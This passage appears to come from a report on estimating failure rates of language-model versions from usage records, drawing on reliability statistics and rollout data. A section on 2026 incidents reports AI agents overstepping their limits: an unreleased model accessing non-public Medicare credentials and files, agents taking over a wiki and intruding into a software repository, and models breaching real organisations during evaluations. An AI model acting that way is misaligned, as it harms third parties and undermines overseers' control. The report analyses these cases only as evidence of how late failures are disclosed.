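The share therefore contributes most to the uncertainty. If OpenAI published it, the high estimate would be 2.7 times the low one instead of 7.6 times. If OpenAI published the exact number of daily messages instead, the ratio would fall to 3.8, and if it confirmed the dates, to 5.7.

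Uncertainty about how often a particular hazard occurs probably affects the estimate more than uncertainty about all three inputs combined. If the hazard appears in anywhere from one message in a million to one in 10,000, GPT-5.2 Instant received between 46,000 and 35 million messages containing it. A provider could narrow this range by classifying a random sample of conversations, but an outsider can't.

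### Where the use runs short

Even in two months, a popular default model gets plenty of use for studying common failures. On the low estimate, a mistake that GPT-5.2 Instant made in one message in 10,000 would have happened more than four million times. Data is scarce for rare situations, models with little traffic, and long agent tasks. A situation that arises once in a billion messages would have come up only about 46 times on the low estimate and 349 times on the high one.

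Long agent tasks are scarce because each one uses so many tokens. The 4.47 trillion tokens that GPT-6.1 Sol processed on OpenRouter would be enough for about 4.5 billion short exchanges of 1,000 tokens. If every task took 10 million tokens, they would cover only 447,000 tasks, and a hazard that arises in one task in 100,000 would have come up four or five times. GPT-6 Astra's 375 billion tokens would cover 37,500 such tasks, so the hazard would probably not have come up. A customer who used as many tokens as the one Altman described could account for 10,000 of those tasks in a month.

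## What failure rates one version's record can support

In the illustrative estimate, the default model received 360,000 messages about a medical emergency in each of its two configurations, and the specialist model received 4,500. If nobody saw a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8 failures per million messages for each configuration of the default model and 7 per 10,000 for the specialist. Both limits are too low if people overlook failures or report them late, or if many of the messages repeat one another.

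Even a correct 95% limit is easy to misread as a guarantee. Salako and Zhao note in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that software worse than its limit can still have up to a 5% chance of a clean record. If a provider released 20 versions with true failure rates exactly at the limit, it should expect one of them to finish with a clean record, even though that version would be no better than the other 19.

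Most records contain some failures. With k known failures in N independent uses, the upper limit is m/N, where m solves

e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer when the expected number is m. With no failures, m is 3, which gives the rule of three. With one failure, m is 4.7, and the default model's limit would rise from 8 per million to 13 per million. With five, m is 10.5, and the limit would be 29 per million. After a single failure, the model would need 58% more messages, with no further failures, to return to its old limit.

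### Missed and late failures

If the true failure rate is p and people notice only a fraction d of failures, known failures occur at a rate of p · d. A record of N uses with no known failure therefore limits p · d to 3/N, and p to 3/(N · d). If d is 10%, 360,000 messages with no known failure give the same limit on p as 36,000 perfectly checked messages with no failure.

The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the kind of failure. Users notice at once when an answer breaks off mid-sentence, but they may never notice a wrong drug dose. Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of the models' errors, particularly on difficult questions. In the same experiments, models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Newer models could therefore make fewer mistakes and still have a lower d.

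Late reports require a second correction. If a failure takes ten days to be discovered, failures from the last ten days are not yet known, so only earlier use counts. The table applies both corrections to a configuration on the last of its 30 days in service.

| | Popular default | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant messages in 30 days | 360,000 | 4,500 |
| Messages more than 10 days old | 240,000 | 3,000 |
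| The same, multiplied by d = 10% | 24,000 | 300 |
| Upper limit on the failure rate | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 100 |

Together, the corrections make both limits 15 times looser. Ten days later, all 30 days of use are old enough to count. The default model's limit then improves to 1 in 12,000, but by that time people are using the next configuration.

A provider can estimate d by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations and checking what share of the failures they find were already known. This doesn't work for a hazard that has produced no failures, so the provider has to use the value of d for a similar but more common mistake. Suppose reviewers find 20 such mistakes, of which users had reported two. The best estimate of d is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. At the bottom of that range, the default model's limit is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 8,000.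 The hazard may also have a different d from the more common mistake.

### Repeated use by the same people

Failures often come in clusters, for several reasons that Salako and Zhao (2022) review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Similar inputs tend to arrive together, so if one makes the software fail, the next may too. A first failure can also leave the software in a corrupted state. Something similar can happen in a chat, because the model's earlier mistake is part of the input for its next answer. Zhao adds that separate requests may share cached data, retrieved documents or a route through the provider's servers.

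To describe such clusters, Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters: x, the failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. Applied to one person's m messages, it gives the chance that all of them go well as

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ) · x / (1 − x))^(m − 1).

When x is small, this is about 1 − x · (1 + (m − 1)(1 − λ)). The m messages therefore count as 1 + (m − 1)(1 − λ) independent ones. Suppose 36,000 people sent the 360,000 messages, ten each, and each person's results are independent of everyone else's.

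| Chance that a failure is followed by another (λ) | Ten messages count as | Independent messages in total | Upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10 | 360,000 | 8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 198,000 | 15 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 68,400 | 44 |
| 100% | 1 | 36,000 | 83 |

The loss can be much greater when one customer sends a large share of the messages. Zhao describes an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A company whose software puts every question into one template tests only that format. If the company sent half of the 360,000 messages, and the model handled its template either always well or always badly, those 180,000 messages would count as a single trial.

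The corrections for clusters and for missed failures shouldn't simply be multiplied, because a cluster may be easier to detect than a single failure. Someone who gets ten wrong answers has ten chances to notice a problem. Multiplying the two corrections is appropriate when the person who believes the first wrong answer also believes the other nine.

Salako and Zhao find that clustering can also make favourable evidence from operation eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In an extreme example, an assessor is 99% sure that a model fails independently once in a million uses. The assessor gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the model has a 10% chance of failing every time and a 90% chance of working every time for as long as the assessor watches it. Under the second possibility, the model has a 90% chance of a clean record of any length. Under the first, it has a 37% chance of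 getting through a million uses without a failure, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through ten million.

After a million clean uses, the assessor should be 98% sure of the first model, but after ten million, less than 1% sure. The first model would probably have failed by then, so the assessor should suspect that the conditions that cause failures haven't arisen yet. This result depends on the assessor considering only two possibilities. If the assessor had also allowed for a model that fails once in a billion uses, the clean record would have favoured that one.

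### Time needed and time available

In the illustrative estimate, the default model receives 12,000 relevant messages a day and the specialist receives 150. The table shows how long each would need to run without a known failure to support a given limit. The third column uses the earlier corrections, with d at 10% and a delay of ten days.

| Limit to be shown | Default, no corrections | Default, corrected | Specialist, no corrections |
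|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 hours | 12.5 days | 20 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 days | 35 days | 200 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 days | 260 days | 5.5 years |
| 1 in a million | 250 days | 6.9 years | 55 years |

Even if people notice every failure immediately, showing a failure rate below 1 in a million takes 250 days, more than four times the 60-day default period. With the corrections, the default model's record can support a rate below 1 in 10,000 within 60 days, but only if the provider doesn't change the configuration halfway through. The specialist model's record can support a rate below 1 in 1,000 without the corrections, but it can't come close to supporting 1 in 10,000.

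Keeping the version available for another year adds little evidence about its failure rate. In the earlier table of phases, it receives 0.9 billion messages in the 300 days after the switch to its successor. About 9,000 of them concern the hazard, which is fewer such messages than the default model receives in a day.

These times are also minimums, because they assume that no failure occurs. A model whose true failure rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of handling three million messages without a failure. If its true rate is one in two million, the chance is 22%. To have a good chance, about 74%, the model needs a true rate of one in ten million, a tenth of the limit being tested.

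A provider might avoid the wait by generating three million emergency messages and running them through the model in a few days. Testing takes much less time when requests are rare in real use. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it takes to test software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time is 1.14 million years for software that handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for software that handles one input a month.

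But generated messages may differ from the ones that frightened people write, and someone still has to judge the answers. At 30 seconds each, three million answers would take 25,000 hours to read. A model could judge them, but it would probably make mistakes more often than once in a million answers. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

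### How late some failures came to light in 2026

The ten-day delay in the example is short compared with the delays in several recent cases. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model working on a research task about spending on medicines accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access took place during internal training and evaluation.

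OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails released by the Australian government. The team found it in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the review followed a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without that incident, the team might have found the case even later.

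OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* adds that the agency checked that inbox only once a day. Another nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about the case, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September. It had therefore taken up to 55 days to discover the case, another 29 to email the agency and another 14 to make the case public, or 98 days in all.

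OpenAI's account of the incident also changed. Its first email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By late September, Anews reports, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. Anyone who had graded the failure's severity on 10 September would have had to grade it again.

If failures of the default model took 55 days to discover, only the first five days of use would count on the last day of its 60-day default period. Those days contain 60,000 relevant messages, or 6,000 after multiplying by d, which is enough to support a limit of 1 in 2,000. If discovery took 98 days, nobody outside the company could support any limit before the successor arrived.

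OpenAI published six other reports of unwanted model behaviour on 16 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one case to October 2025 and another to April 2026. The newspaper also says that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had reported such incidents months after they happened. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in evaluations dating back to April.

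| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Models released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, test of citations | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | GPT-5.1 and its successors, up to GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, task for a group of agents | April 2026 | 16 September 2026 | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, among others |
| Anthropic, evaluations of three models | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
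| Google, cybersecurity test of Gemini | May 2026 | By late September 2026 | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna |

Opus 4.7 had been replaced twice by the time Anthropic disclosed the breaches, but Mythos 5 was still the newest model of its line. It is harder to tell where the models in the other rows fall in their lines. OpenAI's Medicare model was an internal experiment, so the GPT-6 models in the last row, which came later, may not be descended from it.

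The Google row is the least certain. It rests on a short passage in a Ukrainian news report by Bzh.life, which does not identify the Gemini model. If the model was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on 19 May, three successors had come out by late September. The report also calls the case the first of its kind, although Anthropic's case began in April.

These cases come from tests and training, so they are evidence of how long failures take to be discovered, not how often the models fail for customers. Failures in customer use may be discovered sooner, because customers can complain, or later, because privacy rules limit what the company's staff may read. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs and don't cover every known case.

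To disclose failures faster, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, with no fixed deadline for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. These targets can shorten only the time between noticing a failure and disclosing it. In the Medicare case, more than half of the 98 days may have passed before anyone noticed the failure.

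Some older failures may not have surfaced yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. A breach from that month would involve a model from around the time of GPT-5.1, which by October 2026 was already five months from shutdown.

A company may also learn of a failure and decide not to disclose it. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026, but didn't disclose this because it didn't consider it a security incident. NDTV also mentions an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository that OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it. For outsiders, d is therefore the share of failures that someone notices and makes public, and it can't be higher than the share that the company knows about.

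### Which version failed?

A failure counts against a version only if someone can establish which version produced it, and public accounts of the 2026 cases often don't include enough detail to do so. Anews describes the Medicare model as "an experimental internal model" and The Straits Times describes it as unreleased, but neither gives a name or snapshot. Even if its weights later became a released model, the failure would belong to a different served configuration, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age.

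Collections of incidents have the same gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, two public catalogues of AI failures, rely mainly on news reports, so they can't list the snapshot if the reporter never learned it, even if their forms have a field for the version. Users usually can't supply it either, since chatbots don't display their snapshot. Official reports could include it, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a provider can look up the configuration in its own logs.

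If a failure report doesn't identify the model version, the date and time of the failure help. A wrong answer from GPT-5.2 Instant on 5 January 2026 almost certainly came from the first of the two chat versions that Microsoft lists. A wrong answer from "mid-February" could have come from either, depending on when ChatGPT switched. To assign a failure to a version with confidence, an analyst would want the model identifier, the time of the response, the app or host, and a record of whether a fallback model answered.

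Failures that nobody can assign to a particular version worsen the record of every version they might belong to. Suppose people report five failures of the default model over its 60 days but can't say whether they came before or after the change of configuration. Anyone who needs a safe limit on one configuration's failure rate has to count all five against it, which raises the limit from 8 to 29 per million. The same applies to the other configuration, even though one of the two may have had no failures.

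OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes what each of the company's reports will contain, and OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt similar rules. For reliability, the most useful addition would be a snapshot identifier and the amount of use that snapshot had received. Without the amount of use, readers can't calculate a failure rate from the number of failures.

### The limits set out in 1993

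Engineers faced the shortage of failure-free use long before language models. By 1993, aviation rules required catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this was reasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

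Companies that run large AI services have a similar reason to want very low failure rates. A failure that occurs once in a billion messages would happen about three times a day on a service that receives 3 billion messages a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failure is, which could be anything from a misspelt name to fatal medical advice.

Showing that a system has reached such a level is difficult. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. The expected time to the first failure is those 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies under test.

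| Copies running at once | Expected time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Chatbots accumulate operating time very quickly because millions of people use them at the same time. If each message counts as a minute of operation, a default model with 1.2 billion messages a day accumulates 20 million hours of use daily and would reach 10 billion hours in 500 days. That is about as long as GPT-5's whole life on OpenAI's API, but more than eight times as long as a 60-day period as the default model. But this calculation includes every kind of message and assumes that somebody would notice each failure.

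Finding and repairing faults doesn't remove the limit. Frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the software less. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, six repairs reduced a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. They extended the trend to the one-in-a-billion level and estimated that the program would need 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, and that estimate assumes the trend continues far beyond the data.

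Littlewood and Strigini approach the question from what an observer may believe after a period without failure. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system. If it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is 50%, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion of them. Strong earlier evidence can improve the odds, but the observer then relies mostly on that evidence rather than on the operating record.

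Standards writers have accepted much of this argument. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later paper, notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. British guidelines for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower rate had to achieve it through separate safety mechanisms. The cap is close to the corrected limit of 1 in 8,000 for the default model.

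Replacing the system tightens the limit a lot, because t₀ returns to zero. The table uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula to show how likely a version is to run for the next 60 days without failing, if it has had no failures so far and gets the same amount of use each day.

| Days without failure so far | Chance of 60 more |
|---|---|
| 10 | 14% |
| 30 | 33% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 500 | 89% |
| 1,140 | 95% |

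If a provider changes its default model every 60 days, the current version's own record never supports a failure rate lower than the one in the third row of the table. On the day after a switch, the new version's record supports the first row's rate at best. Keeping the same version for 500 days would let its record support a much lower failure rate, but users would go without any improvements in the meantime.

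The new version may be better than the old one, since providers often replace a model to correct its faults. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, most reliability models assumed that repairs succeed. They considered this assumption unsafe for critical software, because a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault may be. In their view, the only apparent way to become confident in a repair was to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing it fail.

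## Carrying a record over from one version to the next

A new default model would start with some evidence of its reliability if part of its predecessor's record could count. Developers usually build a new version to improve on the old one, so discarding the old record at every release seems wasteful. How much of that record can count depends on how sure we can be that the new version is no worse.

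### Adding the records together

Suppose five successive versions each complete 100,000 independent uses without a failure. By the rule of three, each record alone supports an upper limit of 30 failures per million uses. Pooling the records gives 500,000 uses without a failure and lowers the limit to 6 per million.

The pooled figure limits only the average failure rate of the five versions. If their rates are p₁ to p₅, the chance that all five records are clean is about

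e^(−100,000 · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)).

The chance of the clean record depends only on the sum of the versions' failure rates. It is 5% if all five versions fail 6 times in a million, and also 5% if the first four never fail and the fifth fails 30 times in a million. The newest version's failure rate may therefore be five times the pooled figure, and the four older records don't lower the upper limit on it.

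Pooling is most misleading just after a release. If the fifth version has handled only 10,000 uses, the pooled limit is about 7 in a million, but the limit based on that version's own record is 3 in 10,000, about 40 times higher.

The pooled limit would apply to the newest version if each version were certain to be no worse than the one before. The newest would then have the lowest rate of the five, or tie for it, so a limit on the average would also hold for it. But if each of the four replacements has an independent 95% chance of being no worse, the chance that none is worse is only 81%.

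### The not-worse claim

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what an assessor can conclude when a replacement is likely, but not certain, to be an improvement. Their typical case is a nuclear plant where engineers replace a safety system with a supposedly better one that does the same job in the same surroundings.

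The not-worse claim is that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, and c is the probability the assessor assigns to that claim. Regulators of medical devices and railways already rely on similar comparisons, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had given c a value.

In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor describes what the failure rate might be with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Few assessors can justify a complete prior for a system that has barely run. Littlewood and colleagues use a variant called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as c, and then finds which of the priors that fit those beliefs gives the worst answer.

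In the simplest case, the assessor knows the old failure rate p exactly. The expected failure rate of the new system is

c · (expected rate if it is no worse) + (1 − c) · (expected rate if it is worse).

If the new system is no worse, its rate is at most p. If it is worse, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so the rate could be as high as 1, a failure on every use. Therefore

expected new rate ≤ c · p + (1 − c) = 1 − (1 − p) · c.

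If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and c is 95%, the bound is 0.050095, or about 5%. The old record contributes 0.000095 of that, and the doubt (1 − c) contributes 0.05, over 500 times as much. Lowering the old failure rate to one in a million would still leave the bound at about 5%. With the old rate at one in 10,000, c would have to be about 99.99% for the doubt to contribute no more than the old record does.

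A worst case of 1 means a chatbot that fails on every message, and nobody would release one. But the doubt can dominate the expected failure rate even when the worst case is milder. In slides for a June 2025 workshop, Strigini (2025), one of the paper's four authors, considers a system with a 90% chance of one mishap per 10 million missions and a 10% chance of one per 100. The expected rate is about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate.

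Strigini suggests looking for a backup claim, a weaker statement that would still hold if the main one were wrong. Suppose tests before release had established that the new version fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The bound would then be 0.95 · 0.0001 + 0.05 · 0.001, or about 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 5%. Tests far too short to confirm the old failure rate can therefore still be valuable, because they rule out the very high failure rates that account for most of the bound. Real tests would leave some doubt about the backup claim too, which would raise the bound.

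### What clean use of the new version adds

The bound also falls quickly once the new system starts running without failures. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The table shows the worst-case expected failure rate of the new system. (The 2.1% comes from applying their formula, and the other figures are the paper's own, rounded.)

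| Clean demands on the new system | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The first ten demands make the most difference because a system that failed on most demands would almost certainly have failed by then. After n clean demands, the most damaging failure rate left to worry about is a little above 1/n, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would do little harm. Clean use also makes the assessor more confident that the not-worse claim is true.

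The worst case never falls below one in 1,000, however long the new system runs. If an assessor says only that the old rate is at most one in 1,000, the rate could be exactly that, and the new system could be exactly as good. The authors consider this too cautious to be helpful.

To get below that floor, the assessor has to say how good the old system might be. If the assessor gives it a 50% chance of having no faults and c is 90%, the worst case after 10,000 clean demands falls to about one in 27,000. A 50% chance of no faults may be a reasonable belief about simple protection software, but it is hard to defend for a language model, which can answer the same request differently each time.

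A complete distribution for the old system's failure rate also helps, even if it includes no chance of perfection, but the value of c then matters a great deal. In another example, the old system's rate averages about one in 1,000 and may be much lower. After 100,000 clean runs of the new system, the worst-case expected rate is 1.1 in 10,000 if c is 90%. An assessor who ignored the old system could claim that rate with 99% confidence after about 40,000 clean runs. If c is 100%, the worst case after the same 100,000 runs is 2.6 in 100,000, and the assessor who ignored the old system would need 175,000 runs to claim that. The comparison is rough because one figure is an expected rate and the other a confidence limit, but it suggests that when c is 90%, using the old system's record can support a weaker claim than ignoring it.

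### Why the old system's distribution is a poor prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that when an assessor is certain that a new system is better than the old one, using the old system's distribution as the new system's prior is cautious before the new system has run, but may be too optimistic afterwards. If that distribution already reflects the old system's record, using it this way amounts to pooling the two records, because a clean use changes the distribution in the same way whichever system it came from.

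Suppose there is a 90% chance that the old system's failure rate is one in a million uses and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The developer makes a change that has no effect on the failure rate in the first case and lowers it to one in 1,000 in the second. The new system is therefore certain to be at least as good as the old one. The table gives the new system's expected failures per million uses, first with the old system's distribution as the prior and then with the correct one.

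| Clean uses of the new system | With the old prior | With the correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 101 |
| 10 | 3,700 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 92 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

After 1,000 clean uses, the correct expected failure rate is about 40 times what the old prior gives. A system that failed once in ten uses would have almost no chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, so under the old prior, a clean record practically proves that the system is the good one. But the improved bad case fails only once in 1,000 uses and has a 37% chance of producing the same clean record. The record therefore lowers the probability of the bad case only from 10% to about 4%, and that 4% accounts for nearly all of the expected failure rate.

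The improvement made the system safer but also made its remaining fault harder to detect. Something similar could happen when a developer trains a model to avoid a mistake on common requests but the mistake remains on unusual ones. Users would then see fewer failures, and a short clean record would be weaker evidence that the mistake had gone.

The gap is smaller if the old system's rate could lie anywhere in a smooth range. In the paper's example with a complete distribution and c at 100%, the worst case after 100,000 clean runs is about three times what the old prior gives. The pooled 95% limit can still be valid for a system that is certain to be no worse than the old one, because such a limit may be wrong in up to 5% of cases. An expected rate is an average over all cases, so even a 4% chance of a bad system raises it.

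### When a longer old record lowers confidence

*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the not-worse claim to changes in a system's surroundings as well as in the system itself. It describes six situations that could support such a claim. In three, developers change the system by building a replacement with better methods, repairing known faults, or adding an independent safety monitor. In the other three, the software stays the same but moves to easier conditions, such as from a deliberately stressful test to ordinary use. Each situation leaves some doubt, since a good process can produce a bad system and a repair can introduce a new fault.

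They ask how much failure-free operation an assessor needs to see before being 95% confident that the new version meets a required failure rate. In their main example, the required rate is one failure in 100 million runs, and the assessor is already 90% sure that the system meets a stricter design goal. If there is no old version to consider, the new one needs 75.5 million failure-free runs.

A long record for the old version can reduce the number of clean runs the new version needs. But if the old version has very few clean runs, the method requires more than 75.5 million from the new one, even when the assessor is 95% sure of an improvement. If the old record becomes extremely long, confidence in the new version starts to fall. In three of the scenarios, confidence peaks when the old version has completed between 460 and 530 million clean runs.

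The fall occurs because the assessor allows a 5% chance that the new version is worse than the old one, and all of that 5% could belong to the case where the old one is excellent. As evidence accumulates that the old version is excellent, the worst-case prior gives increasing weight to the possibility that the new one narrowly misses the required rate. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, but none of the assessor's stated beliefs excludes it.

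Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, exclude it with a stronger assumption. They write about self-driving cars, which, like chatbots, depend on machine learning and change often. Under what they call unconditional improvement, the new version has probability c of being no worse whatever the old version's true failure rate is. More clean use of the old version then never lowers confidence in the new one in their example. As the old record grows without limit, the guaranteed confidence that the new version meets the required rate r approaches

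c · (1 − g)^n / [c · (1 − g)^n + (1 − c) · (1 − r)^n],

where n is the number of clean uses of the new version and g is the stricter design goal. Before the new version has run, n is 0 and the formula gives c. So if an assessor is 95% sure of the improvement, even an endless clean record for the old version guarantees only 95% confidence in the new one. With r at one in 10,000 and g at one in a million, another 10,000 clean uses of the new version would raise this to 98%.

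Unconditional improvement is plausible when developers keep the old system and add an independent safety check, because the new system should then fail only when the old one would have failed too. Assuming it is harder to defend when the two systems were built separately, even if the newer methods usually give better results. According to the paper, a change made to improve a car's performance also does not necessarily improve its safety.

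By that standard, adding a safety classifier to an unchanged language model is a better candidate for carrying a record over than training new weights. The claim would still cover only some failures. For example, when Claude Fable 5 got its new classifier, an assessor could have had a high c for dangerous answers and a low c for needless refusals.

The records have to separate these kinds of failure as well. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a car's safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A chatbot's total failure rate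 could likewise stay the same from one version to the next while harmful answers replaced needless refusals.

### Confidence built up during a rollout

A provider may care more about whether the next stage of a rollout will pass without a serious failure than about the exact failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates worst-case probabilities for such questions. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the idea to growing fleets of self-driving cars, building on the approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021).

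The calculation starts from the assessor's probability that the system will never have a mishap of the relevant kind. After a period without such mishaps, it gives how much further operation the assessor can be 95% confident, in the worst case, will also be free of them.

| Initial probability that the system never has a mishap | Further operation covered, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
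| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula gives an observer with no earlier knowledge only a 50% chance of a second clean period as long as the first. For an observer who starts out 82% sure that the system is free of the fault, the chance is at least 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the initial belief, especially in the last row, where it is already 95%.

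The multiples apply to the amount of operation, so they cover less calendar time as use grows. With a multiple of 5 and a fleet that grows steadily from zero, the next clean period lasts about 1.45 times as long as the time elapsed so far. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5.

The effect is stronger for a chatbot, because a provider can make a version the default overnight. In the earlier table of phases, the version receives 4.5 billion messages during a ten-day staged start and then 1.35 billion a day as the default. If it had no serious failure in the first ten days and the multiple is 1, that record covers the next 4.5 billion messages, which the version receives in just over three days. With a multiple of 5, the record covers almost 17 days.

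The initial belief is hard to justify for a language model, since few people would claim that the model can never fail in a given way. Bishop and colleagues allow a very small failure rate in place of zero during a short early period, as long as the resulting chance of a mishap is small compared with the risk the assessor accepts. Suppose one message in 100,000 involves the hazard, so the staged start includes 45,000 relevant messages. To keep the chance of a failure among them to 1%, the model would have to fail on fewer than one in 4.5 million relevant messages. The provider would need good reasons to believe this before the rollout, when the new version has no record of its own.

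### Treating versions as a family

Another approach is a two-stage, or hierarchical, Bayesian model, which does not assume that the new version is better. It treats each system's failure rate as a random draw from a common distribution whose shape is unknown. The records of older systems help to estimate that shape, and the new system's failure rate is one more draw. Safety analysts in the nuclear industry have used such models to combine records from several systems.

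A simplified form of the statistical model shows what an assessor can learn from a line of language models. Suppose each version is either good, with hardly any failures, or bad, with one failure in 1,000 uses. Before seeing any records, the assessor considers every possible share of bad versions equally likely. Five versions then complete 100,000 uses each without a failure, enough to establish that all five are good. The chance that the sixth is bad is one in seven, or about 14%.

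Giving the five versions ten million clean uses each would still leave a 14% chance that the sixth version is bad. Half a million uses of five versions provide only five observations of how much versions differ, one for each version. The sixth version's own use is much more informative, and after 3,000 clean uses the chance that it is bad falls to 0.8%.

Littlewood and colleagues object to these models on two grounds. The assessor has to specify a prior for the unknown shape of the common distribution, which is even harder than specifying one for a single failure rate. Someone also has to show that the systems are similar enough to belong to one family. That similarity is a reasonable assumption for nominally identical systems in identical conditions, but it is hard to demonstrate for software.

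The second objection is more serious for language models. Two versions that share a name such as GPT-5 may not have come from the same training process. They may also receive a different mix of requests, as GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant did after OpenAI removed the router for free users. An assessor who treated the two versions as draws from one family would need to separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the model.

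### How sure can anyone be that a new model is no worse?

A provider could try to estimate c from its history of releases. Anthropic replaced its newest Opus model seven times between May 2025 and September 2026. If all seven replacements had been no worse than their predecessors for some kind of failure, and the assessor again started with every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next replacement is no worse would be eight in nine, or 89%. Reaching 95% would take 18 replacements without an exception, or about three years at one every two months.

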